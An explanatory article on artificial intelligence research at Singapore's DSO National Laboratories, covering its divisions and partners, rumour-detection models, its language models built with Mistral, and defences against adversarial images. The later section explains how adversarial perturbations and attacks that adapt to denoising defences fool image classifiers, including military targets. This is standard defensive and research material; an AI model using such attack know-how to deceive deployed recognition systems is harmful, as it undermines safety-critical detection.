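# Artificial intelligence research at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore

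## What DSO is, who does its AI research and what the public record shows

DSO National Laboratories is Singapore's largest defence research and development organisation. It develops technology for the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) and the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF), the main user of its work. It lists its domains as land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Its artificial intelligence work spans several of these, from software that analyses text to an underwater vehicle that classifies what its sonar detects.

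Goh Keng Swee, then defence minister, formed DSO in 1972. He gave it three newly graduated engineers and the job of studying electronic warfare, according to Tham (2022), in *DSO Remains Indispensable to SAF, Crucial to Fourth Service*. Electronic warfare means finding, jamming and deceiving an opponent's radars and radios while protecting one's own. According to a Singapore Government release (1997), this subject was chosen because the SAF could never outnumber an opponent and so needed an advantage in quality, which would last only as long as it stayed secret. DSO began research on protecting computer systems in the 1970s and on AI and robotics in the 1990s, according to Ng (2017), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*.

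The published staff figures differ in what they count. In April 2017 Ng spoke of over 1,500 engineers and scientists, and DSO's press release of the same day, *The DSO Complex* (2017), gave more than 1,500 "technical staff". In July 2022 Tham reported over 2,000 employees, which presumably includes administrators and support staff. DSO's undated description of itself gives more than 1,700 research scientists and engineers, as does its recruitment page for a computing career fair at the National University of Singapore (NUS). The same page advertises for AI developers and data scientists, and only Singapore citizens may apply. None of these figures shows how many people work on AI.

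### DSO, DSTA, MINDEF and the SAF

News readers can easily mistake projects of the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) for DSO's. MINDEF's *Defence Science and Technology* describes how the work is divided. DSTA, a statutory board (a public body with its own legal standing under a ministry), buys equipment for the armed forces, builds defence infrastructure and carries out the ministry's technology plans. DSO does research and development. The Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies works on cyber defence, counter-terrorism and hostile information operations. All three come under the ministry, where, according to MINDEF's *Organisation*, the Future Systems and Technology Directorate draws up the long-term research plans and funds the research. The SAF consists of the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and, since 2022, the Digital and Intelligence Service.

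Roughly, DSO does research and DSTA handles acquisition, but DSTA also does some AI work. In March 2017 the government announced two new laboratories with a starting grant of S$45 million a year, according to Seasia's *Singapore to Invest S$45m A Year in Military Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The robotics laboratory went to DSO, and the analytics and artificial intelligence laboratory went to DSTA. Pioneer's *Towards the Next Gen SAF* confirms this split. The S$45 million covered both laboratories, so it doesn't show how much DSO spends on AI.

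*Singapore's Defence Ministry Partners with France's Mistral AI to Develop Generative AI* (Defensemirror.com, 2025) reports that MINDEF, DSTA and DSO agreed in March 2025 to develop models with Mistral, a French company that develops large language models (neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of it). DSTA's *News Releases* dates a further agreement with Mistral to 18 June 2026. One part of it covers AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a task in several steps using digital tools) and ways to evaluate, monitor and govern them. The other covers drones that navigate by combining camera images with instructions in ordinary language. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter names DSTA and Mistral as the parties and does not mention DSO. DSO engineers may be helping, but no public evidence supports counting the 2026 agreement as DSO's work.

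A project's subject also doesn't show whether it belongs to DSO or DSTA. In October 2026, DSTA announced a partnership with the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab on multi-robot systems, and DSO works on nearly the same topic with a Singaporean university. It is only safe to attribute a project to DSO if a source names DSO.

### The groups that work on AI

DSO's website describes three divisions with a bearing on AI. The descriptions are short and carry no date.

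The Information Division has the broadest role. DSO National Laboratories' *Information* mentions research on "foundational models", large neural networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The stated purpose is to analyse data at scale and eventually to be useful in operations. The division also builds AI tools for DSO's own staff. Much of its other work is in security. It looks for weaknesses in computer systems, runs trial break-ins and designs encryption, including a chip of DSO's own. It also models how parts of national infrastructure depend on one another.

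The Sensors Division works on radar, acoustics and electro-optics (cameras and related devices, including infrared ones). DSO National Laboratories' *Sensors* gives the M400, an underwater vehicle with no crew or remote pilot, as an example of the division's AI work. The vehicle uses AI to process sonar signals so that it can detect and classify underwater threats by itself.

The Robotics Division covers autonomy, guidance, navigation and control, as well as the mechanics of flying machines. DSO National Laboratories' *Robotics* describes the V15, a small unmanned aircraft that takes off vertically, flies on fixed wings and lands itself precisely in confined spaces. The description doesn't use the term "artificial intelligence", and a precise automatic landing doesn't require machine learning. Engineers have long handled such tasks with conventional control theory, deriving the corrections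 from equations for the aircraft's motion. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "autonomous" in DSO's texts whether a system uses machine learning.

Below the divisions are laboratories, whose names mostly turn up in passing:

- **Cognition and Fusion Lab 2** appears as the affiliation of Ng, Du and Ng, in *DSO Cognitive Architecture*, a design that links separate modules for memory and reasoning into one system. Ng and colleagues presented it at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Melbourne in August 2017. The "2" suggests that there was at least one sister laboratory.
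- **The Information Exploitation Lab** appears on the staff page of Chieu, a senior researcher who works mainly on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The latest news item there dates from November 2021. The page lists papers on detecting rumours and checking facts.
- **INFO Software Laboratory** appears in a job notice, DSO National Laboratories' *Artificial Intelligence Research Engineer*, which was online by July 2025. The notice places it in the Information Division and says that it builds software for machine learning, simulation, command and control, and data fusion (combining reports from several sources into one picture).

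DSO may have renamed, merged or closed any of these since. The first two were probably also in the Information Division, because the job notice lists data analysis and fusion among that division's subjects, but this is not stated in the paper or on the staff page. The job notice is weak evidence of DSO's structure but better evidence of the skills DSO wanted to hire, which were Python programming, experience in machine-learning research and experience in testing and deploying software.

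DSO opened a robotics laboratory when it opened its new building in April 2017, so that engineers could build, simulate and test robots before taking them outdoors. At the opening, DSO demonstrated an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle working as a team.

### Research partners

DSO does part of its AI research with outside institutions. DSO National Laboratories' *Our Partners* mentions AI or autonomous systems in three cases.

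The oldest of these partners is the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), the government's main civilian research agency. It has worked with DSO since 1997 on technologies with both civilian and military uses. The listed research areas include "AI and Data Science", electronics, 3D printing, production automation, and biomedical and materials research. DSO highlights a portable COVID-19 test from the partnership but gives no details of the AI work.

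MINDEF established Temasek Laboratories at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) in 2012, and DSO works with it on robotics and AI. The topics are teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, teams of robots, interaction between people and robots, intelligent robotic platforms, and "edge intelligence", which means running AI on the device itself rather than relying on a link to a distant computer. The aim is robots that can operate in complicated urban surroundings, indoors and outdoors.

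The newest is a joint laboratory with the Singapore Institute of Technology. It began in December 2020 with work on urban air mobility (small aircraft carrying people or goods over cities) and cybersecurity. It has since become the Autonomous Systems and Applied Intelligence Laboratory, which officially opened on 9 October 2025 and works on autonomous systems, cybersecurity and future communications.

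DSO also has long-standing partnerships with NUS and Nanyang Technological University, but the topics it lists for them are subjects such as satellites, antennas, lasers and heat injury. Its list of partners is incomplete for AI, so papers and staff pages are a better guide to who works with whom in that field. Chieu's staff page records a joint paper on rumour detection with SMU (Singapore Management University), which is not a listed partner, and research stays by DSO staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Massachusetts.

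### Some terms from machine learning

A **classifier** is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a sonar echo "mine" or "rock", or a thread of messages "true rumour" or "false rumour".

Most current classifiers are **neural networks**. The network receives its input as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing every negative sum with zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces one score for each label. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. If "mine" scores 2 and "rock" scores 0, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%, and the classifier outputs "mine".

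A program sets the weights using examples that engineers have collected and already know the right labels for, called the **training data**. The network predicts a label, and the program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats, often millions of times.

A large network can get very good at its training data by memorising them, so researchers hold back some labelled examples, the **test data**, and report how the network does on those. A good test score is real evidence, but people often read too much into it. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a classifier that does well on echoes from one harbour may do badly over a different seabed. A single accuracy figure can also hide the failure that matters most. If 10 echoes in 1,000 come from mines, a classifier that always answers "rock" is right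 99% of the time and misses every mine. For rare targets, one needs to know how many the system found and how many of its alarms were false.

### How to weigh the sources

Research papers with DSO authors are the most informative sources on DSO's AI. They describe the method, data and scores in enough detail for outsiders to look for mistakes, but they usually can't show whether the Singapore Armed Forces uses anything that came out of the work.

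Official statements, by contrast, mostly explain what DSO's systems are for and give little information about how well they work. The best-known example comes from Ng's 2017 speech. DSO wrote software for the Singapore Maritime Crisis Centre, which monitors about 1,500 vessels a day. The software gives each vessel a unique signature and uses it to gather information about that vessel from many sources, including social media. In 2015 it identified a possible supporter of the Islamic State group on board a tanker, and the authorities barred that person from coming ashore.

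This is good evidence that someone used the software in real operations, but weak evidence of how well it works, because one success doesn't show how often it raises false alarms or misses threats. At 1,500 vessels a day, a system that wrongly flagged one vessel in a thousand would raise about 550 false alarms a year, which a small team could check. At one in fifty, it would raise about 11,000, and the operators might start to ignore it. Ng did not give the actual rate. He also spoke of a "possible" supporter, so his account does not confirm that the suspicion was right even in this one case.

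Suppliers' accounts warrant more caution because companies publish case studies to win customers. Mistral's case study (2026) confirms that DSO took part in the joint project and names mission planning as a use, but it contains no measurements.

Most of the work never appears in any of these forms. At DSO's fiftieth anniversary dinner, Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, called most of its projects "hush-hush" and said he had DSO's permission to mention a few, "briefly and vaguely" (*PM Lee Hsien Loong at the DSO50 Jubilee Dinner*). So the absence of a topic from the public record doesn't show that DSO isn't working on it. The published papers are also an unrepresentative sample, because researchers can publish most freely on problems for which public data exist, such as rumours on social media. Outsiders can't tell what share of DSO's AI work such problems make up.

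## Analysing text: rumour detection and DSO's own language models

Intelligence analysts receive more text than they can read. DSO's Intelligence Analytics Team, under Teow Loo Nin, won a 2018 Defence Technology Prize for developing AI tools to help with this problem. According to the citation in MINDEF's *Fact Sheet*, the tools reduce the effects of information overload and help analysts find important information in time, which saves manpower. The citation doesn't describe the tools' methods or include measurements of the hours saved or how often the tools miss an important document. DSO's research papers describe methods mostly for the narrow task of judging whether a rumour on social media is true, but outsiders can't tell whether the prize-winning tools used any of them.

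### Judging a rumour by its replies

The best-documented case is a rumour classifier from before the era of large language models. Khoo, Chieu and colleagues presented it at AAAI, a major AI conference, in *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020). Two of the four authors worked at DSO and two at Singapore Management University (SMU).

The classifier receives a tweet that makes a claim, together with its replies, and labels the claim a true rumour, a false rumour, an unverified rumour or not a rumour. It uses no other sources, on the theory that people who see a false claim often object to it, ask for a source or post evidence against it. Khoo and colleagues concede that checking claims against trusted sources is more principled, but this may not work for new claims about which little evidence exists.

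Earlier classifiers arranged the thread as a tree, with the claim at the root and each reply attached to the post it answered, so information could pass only between a post and its direct replies. But Twitter users can usually see the whole thread, and someone who replies to the top post may be answering a remark further down. The trees are therefore shallow. In one of the datasets, threads average about 41 tweets, but the trees have an average depth of only 2.8. If one user posts proof that a photograph is old, a tree model cannot directly connect it to a doubt that another user raised on a different branch.

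The DSO–SMU model, PLAN (post-level attention network), replaces the tree with a chronological sequence of posts and processes each post using information from all the others.

It starts by replacing every word with a vector, here a list of 300 numbers, from a public table in which words with similar meanings have similar vectors. To get a single vector for a post, it keeps the largest value that any of the post's words has in each of the 300 positions. From each post's vector the network then computes three more, called the query, the key and the value, using weights that it learned in training. The query of post *i* and the key of post *j* determine how much post *i* takes from post *j*:

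$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from becoming too large when the vectors have many entries. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for each post add up to 1, and the post's new vector $z_i$ is the weighted average of all the values.

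In an invented thread of three posts, the first claims that a bridge has collapsed, the second replies by asking whether this is true, and the third is a reply from someone standing on the bridge. The network is updating the question's vector, and the scores after the division are, say, 2 for the eyewitness's post, 1 for the question itself and 0 for the claim. Raising *e* to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About two-thirds of the question's new vector therefore comes from the eyewitness's post, although neither person replied to the other.

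PLAN repeats this through 12 layers, each with several sets of queries, keys and values in parallel. It then uses a final set of attention weights, one per post, to combine the posts into one vector for the thread. From this vector, the network computes a probability for each label.

Khoo and colleagues also tried to restore some of the information that PLAN discards. One variant, StA-PLAN, labels every pair of posts with one of five relations (parent, child, before, after, or the same post). The network learns vectors for each relation and uses them both to score pairs and to combine the values. Another, StA-HiTPLAN, adds attention between the words of each post, so the network can learn which words matter. A further option records how long after the claim each reply appeared, in steps of ten minutes, because persistent doubt is more informative than early doubt, which is common for any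 surprising news.

### How well PLAN did

The tests used three public collections of Twitter threads. Most of the posts in Twitter15 and Twitter16 were retweets, which Khoo and colleagues removed because they add no new text. This left a few claims without replies. In the training data, the researchers relabelled these claims as "unverified", reasoning that the model had no crowd response to learn from. The change affected about 1.5% of the threads in each collection. They excluded such claims from the test data, so the scores don't cover rumours that have only just appeared, when a warning would be most useful to an analyst.

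| Dataset | Threads | Split between training and test data | Best earlier model | Best DSO–SMU model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter15 | 1,413 | Random | 72.3% accuracy | 85.2% accuracy (StA-PLAN) |
| Twitter16 | 756 | Random | 80.6% accuracy | 87.4% accuracy (PLAN) |
| PHEME | 1,972 | By news event | 37.9 macro F1 | 39.5 macro F1 (StA-HiTPLAN with time delay) |

The 72.3% is the score its developers originally published. The 80.6% comes from an earlier model that Khoo and colleagues retrained on their own version of the data. That model's first published score was 71.8%.

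F1 is calculated for each label from precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the threads with that label that the program finds. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. Macro F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

The gains on Twitter15 and Twitter16 are large, but the PHEME result is much weaker than it looks in a list of best scores. Guessing at random among PHEME's three labels would give a macro F1 of about 32. Plain PLAN scored 36.0, below the best earlier model, which only two of the six variants beat.

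Khoo and colleagues suspected that the model scored poorly on PHEME because of how they had split the data. PHEME consists of threads about a handful of news events, such as the 2014 shooting in Ottawa, and the researchers tested the model on events it had not seen in training. When they instead divided the threads at random, the best variant's score rose from 39.5 to 77.4. A random split puts threads about the same event in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can do well by learning which topics go with which label. They also found that PHEME's replies contain fewer obvious clues. The word "fake" appears for 14.1% of the claims in Twitter15 but only 2.2% in PHEME.

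This also casts doubt on the 85% and 87%, since those come from random splits. *It's about Time* (2023) trained rumour classifiers on older posts and tested them on the newest, and found that random splits had greatly overstated their performance. In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023), the accuracy of the best model on Twitter15, a graph network called Bi-GCN, fell by at least 39.4% under a chronological split of this kind. That figure doesn't carry over to PLAN, which is a different model, but the PHEME score is probably the better guide to how PLAN would perform on a new rumour about a new event.

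PLAN does not use information about who wrote a reply, which is another problem for a defence user. An opponent who controls enough accounts could fill a thread with replies confirming a false claim, and the experiments did not test this.

### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

The word "interpretable" in the paper's title refers to a procedure that shows an analyst which replies led to the verdict. It finds the post with the largest attention weight at the final stage, then, in each of the 12 layers, finds the post most relevant to that one. The three posts that come up most often serve as the explanation.

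For a false claim that a Canadian broadcaster had confirmed a suspect's name, the top reply was a sensible pick, as it included the phrase "doesn't need facts to write stories it appears". The next, an opinion that soldiers on guard should carry weapons and wear protective vests, has no bearing on whether the claim was true. The thread had only five tweets, so even three picked at random would have had a good chance of including the useful one. Khoo and colleagues gave a few such examples but did not measure whether the chosen replies caused the verdict.

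Researchers were debating at the time whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a standard measure of each word's influence averaged only 0.37, where 1 would mean complete agreement. In one negative review, the network put much of its attention on the word "waste", but the prediction stayed the same when the researchers substituted weights that stressed "was".

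Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the constructed weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parts, so swapping in outside weights tests a network that training would never have produced. They also held that several explanations can be valid at once. In one experiment, they copied the attention weights of a trained network into a much simpler one that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews this scored an F1 of 0.905, against 0.863 when every word counted equally and 0.700 with weights trained to be as different as possible from the original ones. The original weights evidently contained information about which words were important. On one medical dataset, though, the weights trained to be different did just as well.

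Both sides of the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output mostly studied recurrent networks, which read text word by word, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still described their positions as based mainly on experiments. There is more reason for caution with PLAN, because after 12 layers of mixing, the vector at a post's position contains material from many other posts. A large final weight on it therefore needn't reflect that post's own words. An analyst could reasonably use the highlighted replies to choose what to read, but before treating them as the reason for the verdict, would want to delete them and see whether the verdict changes.

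### Related papers and later methods

Yeo, a DSO researcher, worked on fact-checking during an attachment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a DSO grant supported the research. The resulting paper, *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019), examined FEVER, a dataset in which a program decides whether a passage of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. A classifier that saw only the claim was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. The people who wrote FEVER's false claims had often just inserted a negation, so "did not" was a strong hint that the answer was "refutes".

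Schuster and colleagues then built 956 test pairs in which every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence against it, so a classifier can't tell which is which from the claim alone. A leading FEVER system scored 58.7% on these pairs, down from 81.8% on the original test, where guessing on the pairs would give 50%. Giving more weight in training to examples that go against the hints raised the score of another classifier, based on the language model BERT, from 58.3% to 61.6%, but lowered its score on the original test by 1.6 points. Much like PLAN on PHEME, the classifiers had learned patterns in their dataset that don't hold elsewhere.

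The group continued its work on rumours in *Coupled Hierarchical Transformer for Stance-Aware Rumor Verification in Social Media Conversations* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a collaboration between Nanjing University of Science and Technology, SMU and DSO, which again provided a grant. The paper's example is a false rumour that Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, had died. The model predicts whether each reply supports, denies, questions or comments on the claim, and uses these predictions to judge the claim. It starts from BERT, which was already trained on large amounts of text, whereas PLAN's attention layers started from random weights. Tested again on unseen events, in a larger version of PHEME, it reached a macro F1 of 39.6, compared with 36.1 for a variant of PLAN. Its accuracy was 46.6%, only slightly higher than a program would get by always answering "true", since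 about 44% of the threads in that dataset are true rumours.

In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025), ChatGPT used only the first post of a thread and still beat all the existing early-detection methods on PHEME, by up to 33.3%. But PHEME's events took place in 2014 and 2015, and ChatGPT's training text probably included later news about them, which may have revealed how some of the rumours turned out.

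Tao, Wang and Jiang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction*, found language models unreliable when used alone, because some are much more likely than others to call something a rumour. In their method, a language model scores each chain of posts from the claim down to a reply, and a second network combines the scores using the reply tree, which PLAN discarded. Their test on PHEME mixes the events at random, a weakness Khoo's team had pointed out six years earlier. *Avoiding Over-smoothing in Social Media Rumor Detection with Pre-trained Propagation Tree Transformer* (2026) also works with whole reply chains, and still uses Twitter15 and Twitter16, two datasets also used for PLAN.

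### Why DSO trains its own language models

Chieu, one of the PLAN researchers, now leads DSO's work on large language models. According to Mistral's undated customer story *Building sovereign defense AI*, his team had been training its own models for years before it worked with Mistral, and it aims to be able to train them from scratch.

One reason DSO wants models on its own premises is that many military networks have no internet connection, so their users can't send questions to a model on a company's servers. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter describes the ability to run Mistral's models on separated networks as a critical requirement of the partnership. The need to work offline doesn't explain why DSO would train models, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the learned weights) and run it without a connection.

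Chieu argues for training models so that DSO doesn't depend on any outside vendor and can withstand supply disruptions. A supplier can't easily take back a model that DSO has already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones or change the terms. A laboratory that knows how to train models could then carry on. Chieu also wants a model that understands local contexts, though adapting someone else's model might be enough for that and would be far cheaper. Training its own models would also make DSO only partly independent, since it presumably still relies on foreign suppliers for the chips.

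### How a mixture of experts works

The joint model with Mistral is a mixture of experts (MoE). In an ordinary language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through all the weights in every layer. An MoE layer instead contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. In a common version, the router computes a score $s_i$ for every expert from the token's vector $x$, keeps the set $T$ of the highest-scoring experts, and combines their outputs $E_i(x)$:

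$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in T} \exp(s_j)}$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, their scores for a token are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router keeps the top two. The layer then weights the outputs of those two by about 0.73 and 0.27, and does not run the others for this token. If each expert had a billion weights, the layer would have four billion but use only two billion for each token.

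The name is a little misleading, because engineers don't normally assign subjects to the experts. The router and experts learn together. If the router favours a few experts early on, those get most of the training and the rest stay useless, so developers add corrections that spread the tokens more evenly. Getting this right at scale takes experience that DSO's team lacked. Chieu told Mistral that published research often lags behind what works in practice, and that the collaboration gave DSO direct access to that practical knowledge.

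### What DSO built with Mistral

The March 2025 announcement described fine-tuning Mistral's existing models (training them further on selected data) and developing a new MoE model. It mentioned mission planning and retrieving relevant information for users.

Mistral reports that the two teams worked in a shared development environment with Mistral's own software, which it later included in Forge, a product for organisations that want to train their own models. Mistral's product page, *Forge*, lists DSO as a customer. DSO therefore used a vendor's tools to pursue independence from vendors. That is consistent with its aim if its engineers can now train the next such model without Mistral, as Mistral suggests, but DSO has not published a model that would confirm this.

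Some of the training text was language material obtained through AI Singapore, a national AI programme. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the models that AI Singapore itself develops for the region's languages. Nothing in Mistral's account indicates that DSO's model is a version of SEA-LION.

Mistral says the finished model has "leading performance in its class on Southeast Asian language benchmarks", but it gives no scores and doesn't name the benchmarks, the competing models or the languages. The choice of languages matters because a model can be good at Indonesian and poor at Burmese. "In its class" presumably means among models of similar size, but Mistral doesn't disclose the size either. It also says the model met DSO's threshold for operational use, without giving the threshold. No independent test results are available.

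*Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on 'sovereign AI'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Mistral's chief revenue officer hopes to compete with Chinese providers by offering customers hands-on support, which is what the DSO story advertises. The claim of leading performance may well be true, but a good benchmark score wouldn't establish whether the model suits the analysts' original problem. That would require knowing how often it misses a relevant document and how often its output includes claims that the documents don't support.

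DSO and Mistral have since begun a second phase, on small reasoning models for autonomous systems in the field. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which often improves the answer on hard problems but takes more computing. A drone or ground robot has limited power and may have to react quickly, so the model has to be small. An MoE might be faster, and NVIDIA, which sells computers for robots and vehicles, promotes the design for such devices because only some of the experts run for each token. But all the experts normally still have to fit in the device's memory, which on a small machine can run out before computing power does. Mistral doesn't say in its account whether the new models will be MoEs. Chieu calls the goal of the second phase ambitious.

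## Recognising objects in images and sonar, and resisting deception

Autonomous systems in the field also have to recognise what their cameras and other sensors pick up. DSO has publicly described two such tasks. One is identifying objects in images when an enemy is trying to mislead the model. The other is detecting and classifying underwater threats with the sonar of the M400, the Sensors Division's uncrewed underwater vehicle.

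### How a small change can fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misreads it. In the standard mathematical version, the attacker starts with an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The attacker then looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the model's error as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than a small limit $\varepsilon$:

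$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every pixel } i$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $L$ is its loss, the error that training reduces by changing the weights. The attacker raises the loss by changing the pixels instead of the weights. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a person sees no difference.

A simple classifier shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and labels the picture "tank" if the total is above zero. A picture of a tank scores 0.8. The attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change takes only 0.0001 off the score, but 10,000 of them take off 1.0. The score falls to −0.2, so the classifier no longer labels the picture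 "tank".

Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved, because most of the changes would cancel out. So a classifier that works well on grainy photographs may still fail against a deliberate attack.

Neural networks often respond roughly linearly to small changes in their input. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives how quickly the loss rises or falls as each pixel changes, and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The method's inventors found that accuracy dropped as the changes grew, according to *Defense against adversarial attacks on deep convolutional neural networks through nonlocal denoising* (2022). Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Keeping the network secret doesn't reliably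 prevent these attacks, since some attackers can find harmful changes without knowing its design. For example, they can attack a similar model, because changes that fool one model often fool the other.

### DSO's 2022 demonstration

DSO showed its work on this problem in July 2022, at an exhibition for its fiftieth anniversary. Terence Neo, an AI scientist there, told Tham that an enemy could add a specific pattern to an object to confuse image-recognition AI. The AI might then miss a military tank, or mistake it for another target or something harmless. DSO had built its own models to resist such attacks, using techniques including image denoising. In the demonstration, DSO's model recognised a picture of the actress Elizabeth Olsen despite the added noise. Tham also reports that the model can detect signs of media manipulation that might fool other AI systems.

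DSO published no robustness figures for the demonstration, and one recognised face is not enough to judge the defence. Outsiders would need to know the model's accuracy on unaltered images and under attack, the size of the changes, and what the attacker knew. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) recommends replacing single scores with curves that show how accuracy varies with the size of the permitted change and with the attacker's effort. A defence that performs well at one point on a curve may fail when the change or the effort is slightly greater.

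The face demonstration is also weak evidence about the tank. Someone altering a digital photograph can adjust every pixel, whereas someone disguising a tank has to paint or attach a pattern that works from several distances and angles and in changing light. This is harder, but the pattern is limited by the area it covers, not by how much it changes each pixel, so it can be as bold as the attacker likes. A denoiser that removes faint speckle might leave a bold pattern untouched, because it looks like real detail.

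### Denoising against an attacker who expects it

The simplest denoiser replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. Faint changes that vary from pixel to pixel partly cancel out, while larger shapes remain, somewhat blurred. Nonlocal denoising averages pixels whose surroundings look alike, even if they are far apart in the image, so it blurs edges less. This is the defence in the 2022 paper on nonlocal denoising. Engineers can also train a neural network on pairs of altered and clean images to predict the clean image from the altered one. DSO hasn't disclosed which kind of denoiser it uses.

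The simple tank classifier also shows how such a defence can look better than it is. Suppose its positive and negative weights are scattered at random over the image. The defender averages the pixels in each block of four before classifying, which leaves the clean picture's score at 0.8. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.025. The original attack would lower the score by 2.5 without the averaging, but by only about 0.63 with it, because most of the changes cancel within their blocks. The classifier still labels the picture a tank, and the defender might report that the attack failed.

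But an attacker who knows about the averaging can choose one direction for each whole block, based on the sum of its four weights. These changes pass through the denoiser intact and take off about 0.94, enough to flip the answer. The denoiser did help, since the attacker needed larger changes than before, but it helped less than it appeared to in the first test.

The same approach works against real systems. The attacker treats the denoiser and the classifier as one function and computes the gradient through both. If the denoiser includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. A convincing test of DSO's defence would therefore need attackers who know how it works and tailor their attacks to it. DSO may well have run such tests privately.

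The main alternative is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. This takes much more computing and often lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. Researchers can also try to prove a limit on how far an attack can move the model's score. This is easy for the undefended tank classifier, where changing each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ moves the score by at most $100\varepsilon$, so a score of 0.8 is safe against any change smaller than 0.008 per pixel. For deep networks the provable limits are usually much looser, and a proof about small pixel changes doesn't cover a pattern painted on a tank.

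### Where research on defences stands

Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, still described these attacks as a significant threat to biometric systems such as those that check identities and control access.

An attacker has more ways to fool a system that detects objects in a scene than one that identifies a single face, because the attacker can make an object disappear, change its label or create one that isn't there. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) is one of the few vision papers with a documented link to DSO, which helped fund it through a grant from AI Singapore. The researchers classified the known attacks, then tested publicly available attack programs against older detectors and newer ones trained on images paired with text. They concluded that the field urgently needs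 standard ways to evaluate robustness. Without them, it is hard to compare defences from different papers or to say how DSO's 2022 models would rank.

The grant number suggests the money came from the Robust AI Grand Challenge, which AI Singapore launched in December 2022 with DSO and MINDEF's Future Systems and Technology Directorate. The three bodies jointly set the research question, which AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges* (2023) gives in full. The question is how to design vision systems for autonomous vehicles that recover at least 80% of their original accuracy after physical attacks. For example, a detector that normally finds 90% of objects would have to find at least 72% under attack. How impressive that would be depends on the strength of the attacker, so a result would mean little without details of the attacks.

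Seven teams applied to AI Singapore's *Robust AI Grand Challenge*, and three won up to S$4 million each for three years. Their methods have to work on object detection, judging distance from a pair of cameras, and semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel as road, vehicle, person and so on. AI Singapore promises the teams real-world data and physical trials, which would test the situation in DSO's tank example much better than a doctored photograph does.

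One team, led by Rui Tan at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), is working on a "moving target defence". The vehicle uses a varied and rapidly changing set of models, so an attacker can't prepare against a fixed one. An attack on one model often works on others trained on similar data, so the models have to differ in their mistakes as well as their weights. The Singapore Institute of Technology (SIT), which is also on the team, describes DSO's role as strategic guidance.

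A second NTU team, under Yang Liu, is building realistic simulated scenes for developing attacks and defences. The third, under Shuzhi Sam Ge at NUS, aims to build a network that adjusts its own behaviour while under attack. A researcher at A*STAR dates this work to 2023–2026 on a project page. AI Singapore's announcements don't report whether any team has reached the 80% target. Teams that do well can receive up to S$5 million more over two years to adapt their methods for civilian and defence use.

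### Vision research by DSO staff and by its partners

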